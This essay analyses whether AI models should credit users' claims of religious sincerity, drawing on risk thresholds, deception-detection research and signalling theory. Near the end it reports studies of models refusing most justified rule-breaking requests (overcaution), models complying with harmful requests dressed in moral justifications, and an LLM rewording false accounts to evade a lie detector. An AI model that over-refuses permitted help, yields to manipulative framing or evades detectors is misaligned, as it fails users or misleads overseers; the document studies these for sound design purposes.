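Suppose a healthy woman of thirty says she is Muslim and asks for a meal and sleep plan for a fast. If she is Muslim, the plan helps her fast comfortably. If she isn't, she may be joining a friend's fast or trying to lose a little weight, and a sensible plan would still do her no harm, so it is worth giving in either case. The assistant might ask whether she takes any medicines or works outdoors in the heat, because her answers could change the plan, but knowing how often she prays wouldn't improve it.

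Now suppose the user is the diabetic man from earlier and takes insulin. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so if he injects his usual dose and eats nothing, he could lose consciousness. If he skips the injection, his blood sugar could rise dangerously. The assistant needs to know which insulin he uses, whether he has recently had a severe drop in blood sugar, whether a doctor has adjusted his doses for the fast, and whether he will test his blood sugar during the day and eat if it is low.

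His answers matter far more than his sincerity. If his doctor has set the doses and he is ready to break the fast, the assistant can help him plan his meals around that advice. If he hasn't seen a doctor and means to reach sunset whatever happens, a meal plan could put him in hospital. His devotion would add to the risk, because a very devout man may be the slowest to eat when he starts to shake. If the assistant gave riskier advice to people because of their deep faith, it would give it to some of the people it could hurt most. The assistant could instead tell him that Islamic law excuses people whom fasting would harm, which may matter more to him than a medical warning.

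OpenAI's Model Spec supports asking about the danger and the user's ability to deal with it. When someone wants advice on an activity that could injure or kill, the model should consider how risky it is and what knowledge or skill would reduce the risk. For example, if a user holds up a chainsaw on a video call and asks how it works, the model should assume he is a beginner and recommend professional guidance. But if a user shows a loose grip on a kitchen knife and asks whether she is chopping correctly, OpenAI considers it a violation to refer her to a professional without mentioning the grip.

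By the same reasoning, the model shouldn't work out insulin doses for a stranger, but it also shouldn't reply to every question about fasting with "see your doctor". It can ask about his health without breaking OpenAI's rule against asking about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, because those questions concern what could happen to him, not why he wants to fast.

In the third case, a mother asks for a schedule so that her son can fast. Even if the assistant were certain that she was devout, it would know nothing about him. It needs to know his age and health, whether he wants to fast, and whether he may stop when he is hungry or thirsty. If he is fifteen, healthy and eager to join his family for a day, the assistant can help with the meals. If he is six and she wants him to go without water through a long summer day, it should refuse, because the fast would put him at risk whether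 or not she is sincere. It can mention that children don't have to fast before puberty, and suggest that he give up one snack or join the family for the meal at sunset.

The law can also require stronger evidence when one person decides for another. In a footnote to *Cooper*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1990 case about a patient who could no longer make her own decisions. Missouri could demand clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted doctors to withdraw life support, partly because someone else was making the request for her and partly because nobody could undo a mistake. The evidence had to concern her wishes, just as the assistant's questions about the boy should concern his health and his wishes.

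### Harm to the user and harm to other people

An adult may take risks with her own body for reasons other people find foolish. Climbers do, and few people would want an assistant to question their motives before explaining how to tie a knot. When a religious practice endangers only the believer, she has a strong claim to decide whether it is worth the risk. The assistant should make sure she understands the risk and look for a safer way to do what she wants.

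This reasoning holds only if the woman made the decision herself. Suppose instead that a Muslim woman who is eight months pregnant writes that her husband says their faith requires her to fast. She has reported his belief and said nothing about her own. The assistant should ask what she wants and whether she has spoken to her midwife. It could also tell her that Islamic law lets a pregnant woman postpone the fast if she fears harm to herself or the baby.

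The formula has a serious weakness when somebody else is in danger, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. A large enough religious benefit to a father could outweigh a real risk to his daughter. Most people would object that she hasn't agreed to take that risk for his peace of mind. A developer can prevent this with a separate limit that bars the AI from giving help that could seriously injure someone who hasn't consented, however likely it is that the user is sincere.

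The limit must cover only serious injury, or it would rule out almost everything. Even a religious procession delays traffic, which might include an ambulance. The limit also doesn't settle the care-home nurse's letter, since frail residents could catch an infection from her whether or not her objection is sincere. Her employer can weigh that danger. But if she asked for help hiding from her employer that she was unvaccinated, the assistant should refuse, because nobody would be left to protect the residents.

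The old woman who has taken the vow of *sallekhana* risks only her own life, but the assistant doesn't know that she is an old woman. Her age, her diagnosis and her doctors' involvement distinguish her from the depressed man of twenty much better than any account of Jain doctrine would. He could claim the same details, and a mistake would be fatal, so this approach gives her little more than a fixed rule would. It does give the assistant a good reason to direct her to a hospice team, who can confirm who she is and could look after her during the fast.

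### When the assistant acts instead of advising

A person who gets bad advice still has time to reconsider before acting on it, and a doctor or relative may step in. An assistant that can send messages and spend money removes that delay. OpenAI said in its September 2025 release notes that it had added principles to the Model Spec for models that act in the world.

Suppose that carrying out an insincere user's plan would cause a loss of 990, but only one insincere user in ten would go through with it after getting advice. The expected loss from wrongly giving advice is then 99, and if sincere users gain 10, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.91. If the assistant carries out the plan itself, the loss from wrongly granting the request is certain, and the threshold rises to 0.99. A claim may therefore be credible enough for the assistant to give advice but not to carry out the plan.

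OpenAI's October 2025 Spec requires an assistant and a user to agree on the limits of a task, such as how much the assistant may spend and when it must stop and ask. The assistant should prefer steps it can easily reverse and limit disruption to everyone, including people who aren't using it. For example, if asked to clear out an inbox, it should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also warns against asking for approval too often, because users may get into the habit of agreeing to everything.

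Suppose a man says his faith requires him to give a tenth of his income to his church. The assistant can explain tithing or help with a budget, as it would for anyone. If he asks it to set up a monthly transfer, it should confirm the amount, the recipient and the account, and check that he will still be able to pay his rent. If he shares the account with his wife, it should ask whether she has agreed. It could schedule one payment first, so that he can spot a mistake before the next. The assistant can do all this without finding out whether he really believes in tithing.

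Messages are harder to reverse than payments. A father who asks for help writing to a son who has left the faith can reconsider a draft, but he can't take back an email telling the son that he is no longer part of the family. Before sending it, the assistant should show the father the final wording and the address, and perhaps suggest that he wait a day. It shouldn't send anything unasked because it has inferred that his religion demands it. OpenAI forbids that even in secular disputes, where a model may advise a user about a difficult colleague but must never contact the colleague unasked.

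Asking for confirmation mainly protects users from misunderstandings. It does much less to protect other people from a dishonest user, who will simply confirm the lie. If the nurse has invented her objection, asking "Shall I send this to your employer?" won't stop her, though she might hesitate if the assistant also reminds her that she is vouching for every statement in the letter. In cases like hers, the assistant can let the user send the letter herself. Sending it from her own account takes a few seconds, so a sincere nurse loses almost nothing, and she remains responsible for its truth.

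### Whether unfamiliar practices would face more suspicion

People tend to notice the dangers of other people's customs more than those of their own. An assistant trained mostly on text by outsiders to a religion could do the same, and a rule that ties scrutiny to risk would then seem to justify questioning minorities. Suppose one user wants to skip breakfast and eat only between noon and eight because a fitness magazine recommends it, and another wants to fast for Ramadan. If the assistant plans the first user's meals but asks the second for a doctor's approval, it has probably mistaken unfamiliarity for danger. Treating them differently would be fair only where the risks differ. The Muslim will go without water, so a warning about dehydration is reasonable, but he doesn't need a warning about missing a daytime meal any more than the dieter does.

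The best reply is for developers to decide in advance what counts as high stakes. They can consider how badly someone could be injured, whether the injury would be permanent, and whether it could happen to someone who hasn't agreed to the risk. They should ignore how strange the practice looks. They can check their judgement by comparing the religious case with a secular one that carries the same physical risk. If an AI asks a pilgrim about his heart before he walks barefoot up a mountain but doesn't ask a hiker planning the same barefoot climb, it is treating one of them wrongly.

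Courts have recognised the danger of confusing oddness with harm. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that jurors might commit someone to a hospital because of a few instances of unusual conduct, and raised the standard of proof partly to discourage this. The trial judge in Cooper's case remarked that "normal is like us", and concluded that normality was the wrong test of whether a defendant was competent to stand trial.

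Fixed criteria would remove much of the unfairness, but people disagree about what counts as an injury. Suppose Jewish parents want help arranging their newborn son's circumcision. The operation permanently removes healthy tissue from someone who can't consent, so a strict reading of the criteria would put it in the highest category. The parents regard it as his entry into a covenant, most countries allow it, and an assistant would normally help them find a qualified person. If the assistant makes an exception because circumcision is common and legal, a family from a small community that marks a child's cheek with a shallow cut can fairly ask why its custom gets more scrutiny, and the developer can't justify the difference by physical effects alone.

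An assistant can also be biased in how it values the benefit to the believer. If the possible loss is 90, an assistant that values a rite at 90 needs to be only 50% sure that the user is sincere, but one that values it at 10 needs to be 90% sure. Outsiders can see a burn or a scar, but they can't easily see what it means to a family to bury a grandfather without the proper rites. An assistant that measures injuries carefully but guesses at religious value will probably set the bar too high for the faiths it understands least.

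Accepting whatever value the user puts on the request doesn't solve this. Someone who believes that his soul depends on a rite may sincerely consider its benefit infinite, which would bring the threshold down to zero. Anyone could then justify any request by claiming that damnation was at stake. The developer has to limit how much a religious benefit can count, and believers who think the limit is too low will have a reasonable complaint that measuring injury can't settle.

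## Whether sincerity can be read from text

If an assistant could tell from wording whether a user was sincere, it could help sincere users and turn away lying ones without looking for evidence outside the conversation. Researchers have tried for decades to detect lies from wording, because it is a better clue than the shifty glances people usually look for. They have had some success with lies about events, but their results for false statements of belief are much less consistent.

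### Twenty-five years of automated lie detection

To detect deception automatically, researchers typically collect statements that they have labelled true or deceptive, turn each one into numbers (such as how often it uses the word "I"), and train a program to predict the label. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports of such work and pools the results of 3,653 programs on 97 datasets. It estimates the average accuracy at 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), assuming an even mix of true and deceptive statements, where guessing would be right half the time.

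People who rely on intuition to detect lies do barely better than guessing. But trained coders who score statements by hand, for features such as sensory detail, are right about 70% of the time, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that 70% to 75% is the limit for detecting lies from words.

Large language models have not made lie detection from text more accurate. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues found that these models scored 1.2 percentage points below simple statistical methods such as logistic regression. Smaller language models scored 3.5 points above the simple methods, probably because researchers had trained them for the task. With the large models, researchers had mostly just asked for a verdict. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the comparison leaves out models released since then.

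### Why the average may be too high

Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of a video they had also seen. In another 110, researchers told participants whether to lie and trusted them to comply. Programs tested on these unchecked statements scored 5.7 points higher, perhaps because lies and truths told on instruction are easier to tell apart than those in ordinary life. Researchers could never fully check a dataset of religious claims, because they would have only the participants' word for what they believed.

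The topics studied are also a poor match for claims of moral or religious commitment. About 42% of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and a quarter used the same set of hotel reviews, in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from paid online workers. A program would appear to detect lies in that set even if it had only learned to tell holidaymakers from paid writers.

Fewer than a quarter of the programs were tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, and those that were scored up to 4.7 points lower on average. Some earlier programs did no better than chance when the subject changed. For example, one that could detect false opinions could not do the same for false intentions. An assistant would encounter changes like this all day, such as when a Lutheran asks about a funeral and then a Sikh asks about motorcycle helmets.

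### A test with professed beliefs

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, came closer to the problem an assistant faces. They define deception as a mismatch between what people claim and what they believe, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who argues that the Earth is flat is therefore deceptive only if they don't believe it. A stated commitment is insincere in the same sense.

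The three DeFaBel collections contain arguments that people were asked to write about 30 questions on which opinions differ, such as whether camels store water in their humps or whether watermelon seeds cause indigestion. The earliest collection has 1,031 German texts, whose writers argued for an assigned statement and only afterwards reported whether they believed it.

The researchers then worried that writing the argument might have changed the writers' minds. For a new German collection of 968 texts and an English one of 804, participants each chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one against it. To make people try harder, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

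Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying, such as writing less, avoiding "I", using more negative words, and giving fewer details of time and place. Velutharambath and colleagues measured dozens of such features in honest and deceptive texts. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three DeFaBel collections. Some did in four older English collections, but the correlations were weak and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. A standard score for "authentic" language tended to be higher in honest texts when people gave opinions, but higher in deceptive texts when they made short statements on subjects of their choice.

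The researchers then tested several kinds of program on topics that had not appeared in training. The table shows the share of texts that each program classified correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right.

| Collection | What people wrote | Best program using word features | Language model trained for the task | GPT-4o-mini with simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, English | Arguments about factual statements | 53% | 53% | 47% |
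| DeFaBel, newer German | Arguments about factual statements | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Cross-cultural | Opinions on moral issues and friends | 66% | 62% | 51% |
| DecOp | Opinions on moral issues | 74% | 78% | 51% |
| Open domain | Short statements on any subject | 58% | 72% | 63% |

On the English DeFaBel texts, every model scored between 47% and 53%. With only 150 texts, differences of a few points mean little. Larger models and more detailed instructions didn't help much. Prompting the smaller models to reason step by step made them label more texts as deceptive but didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

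When given simple instructions, the language models classified nearly every text as honest. Velutharambath and colleagues studied the explanations that one model, Mistral-7B, gave for its errors. When it wrongly classified a text as honest, it often cited the writer's personal beliefs and values, as if expressing a belief were evidence of holding it. One participant who didn't believe that camels store water in their humps argued that they do, and called the idea that the humps hold fat a common misconception. Mistral's explanation for classifying this text as honest was that the writer was correcting a misconception.

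The DecOp results are the best evidence against the researchers' pessimism. Participants argued for and against their own views on issues such as abortion and euthanasia, which are much closer to religious commitments than claims about camels are. A trained model classified 78% of these texts correctly, and a small Llama model given just four examples reached 80%. People used "I" noticeably more when they gave their real opinion. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the models learned quirks of how DecOp was collected, since the same Llama setup got only 50% on the English DeFaBel texts.

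Another explanation is that people write differently about moral questions they care about, and that DeFaBel's participants, who wrote about trivia, had no convictions to argue against. They were also trying to persuade someone, and a skilled arguer may sound the same on either side. But the cross-cultural collection covers similar moral issues, and the trained model scored only 62% on it. A developer couldn't assume that a detector would do as well on claims about fasting or vaccines as on DecOp.

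### Tests with newer models

Newer models did no better in tests published in August 2026. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two older models on 700 statements from five datasets. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as for people. Claude was the most accurate of the four on average, though stronger models have since come out. Average accuracy was about 50% to 54% on true and false opinions about friends, the material closest to a professed belief.

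Markowitz and Levine also tried to help the models by giving them one of seven theories of deception to work from, and in half the tests they added passages from the research literature. The passages did not change accuracy. The choice of theory changed accuracy by only eight points but had a large effect on how often the models judged statements truthful. Models using a theory that people are honest by default judged 88% of statements truthful, while models told to look for verifiable details judged only 32% truthful. A developer could similarly make an assistant more credulous or more suspicious without making it much better at telling who is lying.

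Models have done better on some material. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reported nearly 80% accuracy on transcripts from real trials, but accuracy only slightly above chance on opinions about friends. Witnesses in court describe events in detail, and the trial dataset's labels came from evidence and verdicts. A user who mentions her faith in a chat usually gives no detailed account of events and no evidence to check her claim against.

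### What a detector's verdict would be worth

Suppose, generously, that a detector is 74.4% accurate on statements of faith, for sincere and insincere users alike. Its usefulness also depends on the *base rate*, the share of people making a given claim who are insincere. If 1,000 users make the claim and 50 of them are insincere, the detector catches about 37 of the 50 but wrongly flags about 243 of the 950 sincere users. Only about 13% of the 280 people it flags are insincere, so an assistant that refused them all would turn away more than six sincere users for every insincere one.

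An assistant that believed everyone would be right 95% of the time, which is much better than 74.4%. In two of Markowitz and Levine's datasets, taken from interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game, 84% and 93% of the statements were true. The models were right between about 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the theory they used, so believing every student would have been more accurate than any of them. Loconte and colleagues found the same problem across the field. They predict that in datasets where nine-tenths of the statements are of one kind, either true or false, the average program would be right less often than one that always gave the more common answer.

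A detector's verdict still changes *p*, the probability that a particular user is sincere. A verdict of "sincere" multiplies the odds of sincerity, *p* / (1 − *p*), by the detector's accuracy divided by its error rate. At 74.4% accuracy, that ratio is 0.744 / 0.256, or about 2.9. A verdict of "insincere" divides the odds by the same ratio. The table compares this detector with one that is 54.6% accurate, as the models were in Markowitz and Levine's tests.

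| Detector's accuracy | *p* before the verdict | *p* after "sincere" | *p* after "insincere" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| 74.4% | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| 54.6% | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| 54.6% | 50% | 55% | 45% |

The earlier formula gave a threshold of 99% for requests where a liar could cause lasting injury, and none of these verdicts reaches it. A detector would have to be about 84% accurate to raise *p* from 95% to 99%, and 99% accurate to raise it from 50% to 99%. For a harmless request, such as one for a halal recipe, the assistant should help whatever the verdict.

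That leaves requests with moderate stakes, where a detector could sometimes be useful. Take the earlier case in which helping a sincere user does 10 units of good and helping a liar does 90 units of harm. If the assistant credits all 1,000 users, the net benefit is 950 × 10 − 50 × 90, or 5,000. If it credits only those whom the 74.4% detector passes, it helps about 707 sincere users and 13 liars, for a net benefit of roughly 5,900. The detector raises the net benefit by about 900, but the assistant refuses about 243 sincere users.

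This benefit disappears if accuracy is below about 68%. At 54.6%, the total would be about 3,100, so the assistant would do better to ignore the detector. The decision therefore depends on whether a detector's accuracy on professed belief is around 74.4% or close to chance, and no one will know until someone tests one on such claims.

Real detectors also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The model that scored 78% on DecOp correctly classified 95% of the honest texts but only 61% of the deceptive ones. Among the same 1,000 users, it would flag about 31 liars and 48 believers, which is a much better ratio than before, but most of the people flagged would still be telling the truth.

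### Why belief is harder to judge than an event

Two of the main theories of verbal lie detection depend on the speaker describing an event. According to one, memories of real experiences contain more sights, sounds and places than invented ones. According to the other, liars avoid details someone could check, such as the name of a restaurant. A man who says he was at his sister's wedding can describe the hall and name the guests. If he says that God forbids him to work on Saturdays, he has no scene to describe. He could recount the sermon that convinced him, but an unbeliever at the same service could describe it equally well.

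Researchers training a detector would have the same difficulty. They can film a staged theft and know who took the wallet, but to label a statement of faith as sincere or not, they have to ask the person what they believe. If the person lies again, the label is wrong, and a program trained on it learns the mistake. Paying people to write insincere statements of faith would produce clearer labels, but those writers wouldn't have the motives of someone trying to get around a rule.

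People can also be unsure of their own convictions. A woman may pray every night and doubt that anyone is listening. She might write "I believe" on Easter Sunday and hesitate over the same words in November. A detector that must label her sincere or insincere may be wrong either way. If her sentences are full of "perhaps" and "I think", it may misclassify her honest doubt as deception, since hedging is traditionally listed as a sign of lying.

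The signs of lying also vary between cultures. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than truth-tellers, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more. They also cite research finding that people using a second language may give shorter, less detailed accounts, which resemble a liar's even when they are true. A detector trained on Americans could therefore flag a recent immigrant as lying because of her English. Loconte and colleagues report that 82% of the studies they reviewed used English datasets, so most existing programs have had little data from which to learn these differences.

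Most users also write very little. The English DeFaBel texts averaged about 90 words and punctuation marks, whereas "my faith requires this" is four words. Programs did reach 72% on the open-domain collection, whose statements averaged nine words, but many of its lies were false statements about the world. A model may recognise those from general knowledge, which doesn't include what a stranger believes.

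### Statements of faith written by AI

A chatbot can write a fluent statement of faith for anyone who asks, so a sincerity detector may have only the chatbot's words to judge. Those words reflect the chatbot's training more than the user's beliefs.

AI rewriting can also defeat a detector. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) took invented accounts of past experiences that a trained program had confidently identified as false. They asked Llama 3.3 to reword the accounts so that they seemed true while keeping their meaning. The program then identified only 9% of them as false, compared with 47% when people did the rewording.

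Llama had up to ten attempts at each text and saw the program's score after each one. An ordinary liar would not have these advantages, but Llama usually needed only two or three attempts. Pfründer and colleagues' analysis also suggests that it made the same general changes each time, all of which made the text seem more truthful, instead of targeting particular signs of lying. A user who asked a chatbot to improve her letter might therefore make it seem somewhat more truthful without trying to fool anyone.

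The closest evidence on writing that is false from the start concerns product reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor language models could distinguish AI-written fake reviews from real ones. Some models classified nearly every review as real. People tended to distrust reviews that were very positive and flawlessly written, including some genuine ones. A pastor or an employer with the same instinct might doubt a sincere believer because her letter was too polished.

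Sincere people use AI for writing too, so detecting that a machine wrote the text wouldn't show that the user was insincere. Detection is also difficult, even for careful researchers. Velutharambath and colleagues banned AI tools, checked how long each participant took and looked for telltale formatting, but they concede that some machine-written texts may have got through.

### Whether follow-up questions would help

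An assistant might judge sincerity better if it asked questions, as detectives do, instead of relying on one written statement. *Verbal Lie Detection* (2022), a review of the research, explains why interviews can expose liars. A guilty suspect keeps his story simple and offers few leads because he knows something that would give him away, while an innocent one is afraid of not being believed and tends to say more. Some interview methods widen this difference, for example by making lying more mentally demanding. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which such methods reached 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews.

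These methods work less well on a professed belief. A burglar has to avoid mentioning the broken window, but someone who has invented a religious objection only has to hide that they invented it. Typing also removes much of the pressure, because a user can take an hour over a difficult question or paste it into another chatbot and copy the reply.

One method does address opinions directly. Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *All mouth and trousers?*, asked 110 people about the actions of protesters. Half gave their real opinion and half pretended to hold the opposite one. Everyone gave reasons for their stated opinion, then played devil's advocate by arguing against it. The method depends on people knowing more good reasons for what they really think. Honest participants should therefore argue better for their stated opinion than against it, and liars should do the reverse, since they believe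 the devil's advocate side.

The honest participants offered more supporting arguments, and their answers sounded more plausible, immediate and clear. But the liars were no better at playing devil's advocate, perhaps because the researchers had simplified that question. So part of the method worked on average, but the two groups of 55 may overlap a good deal, and the result doesn't show how often an interviewer could classify one person correctly.

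An assistant could try something similar by asking the nurse why she objects to the vaccine, then asking for the best religious argument in favour of it. If she argued for the vaccine with much more conviction, that would be some reason to doubt her sincerity. But many devout people have one reason for a practice, that God commands it, and see no need for others. A user could also easily beat the test by asking a chatbot for as many supporting arguments as they want.

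Questioning can also create the evidence it is meant to find, because anyone who answers enough questions about the same events is likely to get a detail wrong. Affolter, in *Regular matters* (2021), describes how officials in a Swiss asylum office questioned applicants until they either had enough grounds to reject the claim or were convinced it was true. She calls this "digging deep" and argues that it helps produce the contradictions that officials then treat as lies.

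A believer is at least as likely to give answers that seem inconsistent under repeated questioning. Asked ten ways whether she would ever accept a vaccine, the nurse might say "never" at first and then admit that she would if her child's life depended on it. An assistant could take this for a contradiction, when she may only be thinking seriously about the question for the first time. A developer who wanted to use follow-up questions could limit the risk by fixing their number in advance, so that the model couldn't keep asking until it got an answer it could use as a reason to refuse.

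### Whether a long history would help

An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations has much more text to work with. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022) notes that studying people over time lets an investigator compare them with themselves. If a user always writes in short, plain sentences, a short, plain statement of faith is no reason to doubt her. If her messages are usually chatty but the statement reads like a legal brief, she may have copied it.

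In theory, repeated verdicts could also add up to near certainty. If a detector with 74.4% accuracy classified two separate statements by the same user as sincere, and its mistakes were unrelated, *p* would rise from 95% to about 99.4%, enough to pass the 0.99 threshold. But its mistakes would almost certainly be related, so even ten verdicts on one person may provide little more evidence than one. A liar whose style gets past the detector once will probably get past it again, and a believer whose style looks evasive will probably be flagged each time.

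A user's history may be more useful because it can show what she said before she had anything to gain, but none of the detection studies measured how much such evidence improves a judgement about belief. Loconte and colleagues list personal opinions and feelings among the subjects that still need study.

Time can also change the belief itself. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* warns that during a long investigation suspects may convince themselves that their lies are true, which makes them harder to catch. A thief who comes to believe he was at home that night is still wrong, but someone who falsely professes a belief can come to hold it, which makes the claim true. Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he is a Buddhist because he wants help getting vegetarian meals at work, and keeps up the pretence by asking it for recipes and short readings. After three years he may have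 become a Buddhist, and the assistant could not tell from his messages when that happened.

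## Whether moral claims would be abused if credited

One man posed as a Buddhist because it got him help with his meals. If an assistant gives better answers to people who state a belief, anyone who wants those answers has a reason to state it, and the assistant can't reliably tell from the wording who is pretending. How many people would pretend depends mainly on what they would gain and how much effort or risk the claim involves.

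### When an unverifiable claim is worth hearing

"My faith requires this" is *cheap talk*, a message that is equally easy for sincere and insincere people to send. It can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting. It proves that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that the messages become more informative as their preferences move closer together.

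Suppose users' need for a religious exception runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The assistant wants to give help equal to the need, but each user wants 0.1 more than that. If the assistant believed exact figures, users would exaggerate. They can credibly say only whether their need is below or above 0.3, and the assistant then gives the average for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. Someone with a need of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Users with less need prefer the smaller amount and those with more prefer the larger, so nobody gains by lying. If users wanted 0.25 more than they needed, even this two-way report would not be credible, and the assistant would learn nothing from it.

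According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can't convey any information. A request for a halal recipe is close to the first case, because someone who doesn't want halal food gains nothing by asking for it. The choir leader's request for the words of a modern hymn is closer to the second, because people who only want free lyrics would make the same claim.

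People are more honest than the theory predicts. In the experiments in Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), senders revealed less when their interests diverged from the receiver's, as expected, but they consistently revealed more than a purely self-interested sender would. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying has no drawback for the speaker, as one end of a continuum, and many people would be uncomfortable making a false statement of faith. A devout Christian might refuse to pose as a Muslim just to get help with a recipe or a letter. But an assistant can't rely on this reluctance when a request is dangerous, because the people most willing to hurt someone are probably also the most willing to lie.

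### Claims that cost something to make

A claim is more convincing if making it brings a burden that insincere people wouldn't accept. Michael Spence developed this idea in a 1973 paper on hiring, in which education can signal ability because able workers find it easier to acquire. Alternative service similarly makes conscientious objectors' claims more convincing. In the Second World War, the United States sent objectors who refused all military duties to civilian camps, where they worked without wages. From 1984 West Germany dropped the oral hearing for most objectors and made civilian service a third longer than military service.

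Suppose avoiding the army is worth 10 to a man who would rather stay at home, and 50 to a man who believes that killing in war is murder. If an exemption requires civilian service, and avoiding that service is worth 20 to each of them, only the second man will apply, and no tribunal has to judge his sincerity. Requiring service works less well in wartime, when a man who is only afraid of dying may also value an exemption at 50. It also burdens the sincere man, even though the state thinks he deserves the exemption.

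Writing a long, thoughtful statement used to take effort, but with AI it takes almost none. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with their price. Before chatbots spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who put in the effort to tailor their proposals were also more likely to complete the job. After AI writing tools arrived, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

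Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Their results concern ability rather than sincerity, but a page about one's religious convictions has likewise become easy to write.

An assistant could add a fee or a day's wait, but a fee would exclude poor believers, and a wait wouldn't help someone whose fast begins tomorrow. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines *social burden* as the money, time or effort a deserving person must spend to get the right decision. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, when people try to game an institution's rule, the institution can't make it more accurate without increasing that burden.

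### How crediting a claim changes who makes it

Suppose an assistant refuses a certain kind of help, and 40 users truthfully say their religion requires them to get it. Another 200 people want the same help but don't hold the belief, and they don't claim to because it wouldn't get them the help. A developer who studied the claims would find them all sincere and might decide to credit them, but some of the 200 could then learn to make the same claim.

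| Share of the 200 who learn to make the claim | Insincere claimants | Share of claimants who are sincere | Net benefit of crediting every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 / 40 = 100% | 400 |
| 5% | 10 | 40 / 50 = 80% | −500 |
| Half | 100 | 40 / 140 = about 29% | −8,600 |

The last column uses the earlier values for a request with moderate stakes: 10 units of good for each sincere user and 90 units of harm for each liar. Crediting everyone does more harm than good once five of the 200 make the claim. If each liar caused only 2 units of harm, crediting everyone would break even when all 200 made the claim. A detector that was right 74.4% of the time would help only a little, since a verdict of "sincere" would raise the probability that a claimant is sincere from 29% to about 54%.

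The share of these claims that are insincere depends on the AI's policy for crediting them, so a developer can't measure it once and rely on the figure. It could also change quickly, because a wording that works for one user will often work for others on the same model, and users can post it online within hours.

American school vaccination rules show that a policy can change who makes a religious claim. Most states let parents refuse vaccines for religious reasons, and some also accept other personal beliefs. *Religious Vaccine Exemptions in Kindergartners* (2019) compared the two groups of states from 2011 to 2018 and found that religious exemptions were about a quarter as common where parents could also cite personal beliefs. After Vermont stopped accepting personal beliefs in 2016, the average share of kindergartners with a religious exemption rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. Public Health Post's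 *Blotchy Excuses* describes a similar change in Washington State, which ended personal-belief exemptions from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 2019. Personal-belief exemptions fell from 3.7% to 2.0% of students, and religious exemptions rose from 0.3% to 1.4%.

Vermont's parents are very unlikely to have become so much more religious so quickly, but the new claimants weren't necessarily lying. A mother with both religious and other objections may have ticked the personal-belief box while it was available. The figures cover whole states, so they don't show which parents switched or what those parents believed.

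Parents switched exemptions much less when the only one left needed a doctor's support. *State Repeal of Nonmedical Vaccine Exemptions and Kindergarten Vaccination Rates* (Bald, Gold and Yang, 2025) studied four states that ended all religious and personal-belief exemptions. Overall exemptions fell by 3.2 percentage points within three years, while medical exemptions rose by only 0.4 points. A parent can claim a religion on a form, sincerely or not, but a medical exemption requires a doctor to say that the child has a medical reason.

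### Moral justifications for harmful requests

*Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) found that five AI models often complied with harmful requests presented as morally justified. This is a good reason for an AI not to give dangerous help just because a user offers a moral justification, and it supports OpenAI's rule that moral arguments can't change how a model interprets higher-level rules.

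The finding doesn't show whether a user's statement about their own faith has the same effect. A moral justification is an argument that the act is right, whereas "I'm a Buddhist" is a claim about the speaker that a model could accept without treating the act as more justified. The tests also used models such as GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, which are much older than today's best, and newer models may be harder or easier to persuade. Because the tests were deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, they don't show how many ordinary users would invent a religion to get a modest exception.

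### What suspicion costs sincere users

A developer worried about abuse could tell its assistant to give moral claims no weight. That would hurt sincere users, and models already refuse many requests that have a good moral reason behind them. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Blind Refusal* with 1,290 invented requests for help in breaking a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust, absurd, badly applied or imposed by someone with no right to do so, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. In the rest, included for comparison, the rule was sound.

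Pattison and colleagues found that 18 model versions, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused 75.4% of requests for help where breaking the rule was justified. They counted sympathetic replies with no usable help as refusals. Some requests called for dangerous knowledge, which would explain a refusal, but the models also refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't. In more than half of all the refusals, the model had considered the reasons against the rule and declined anyway.

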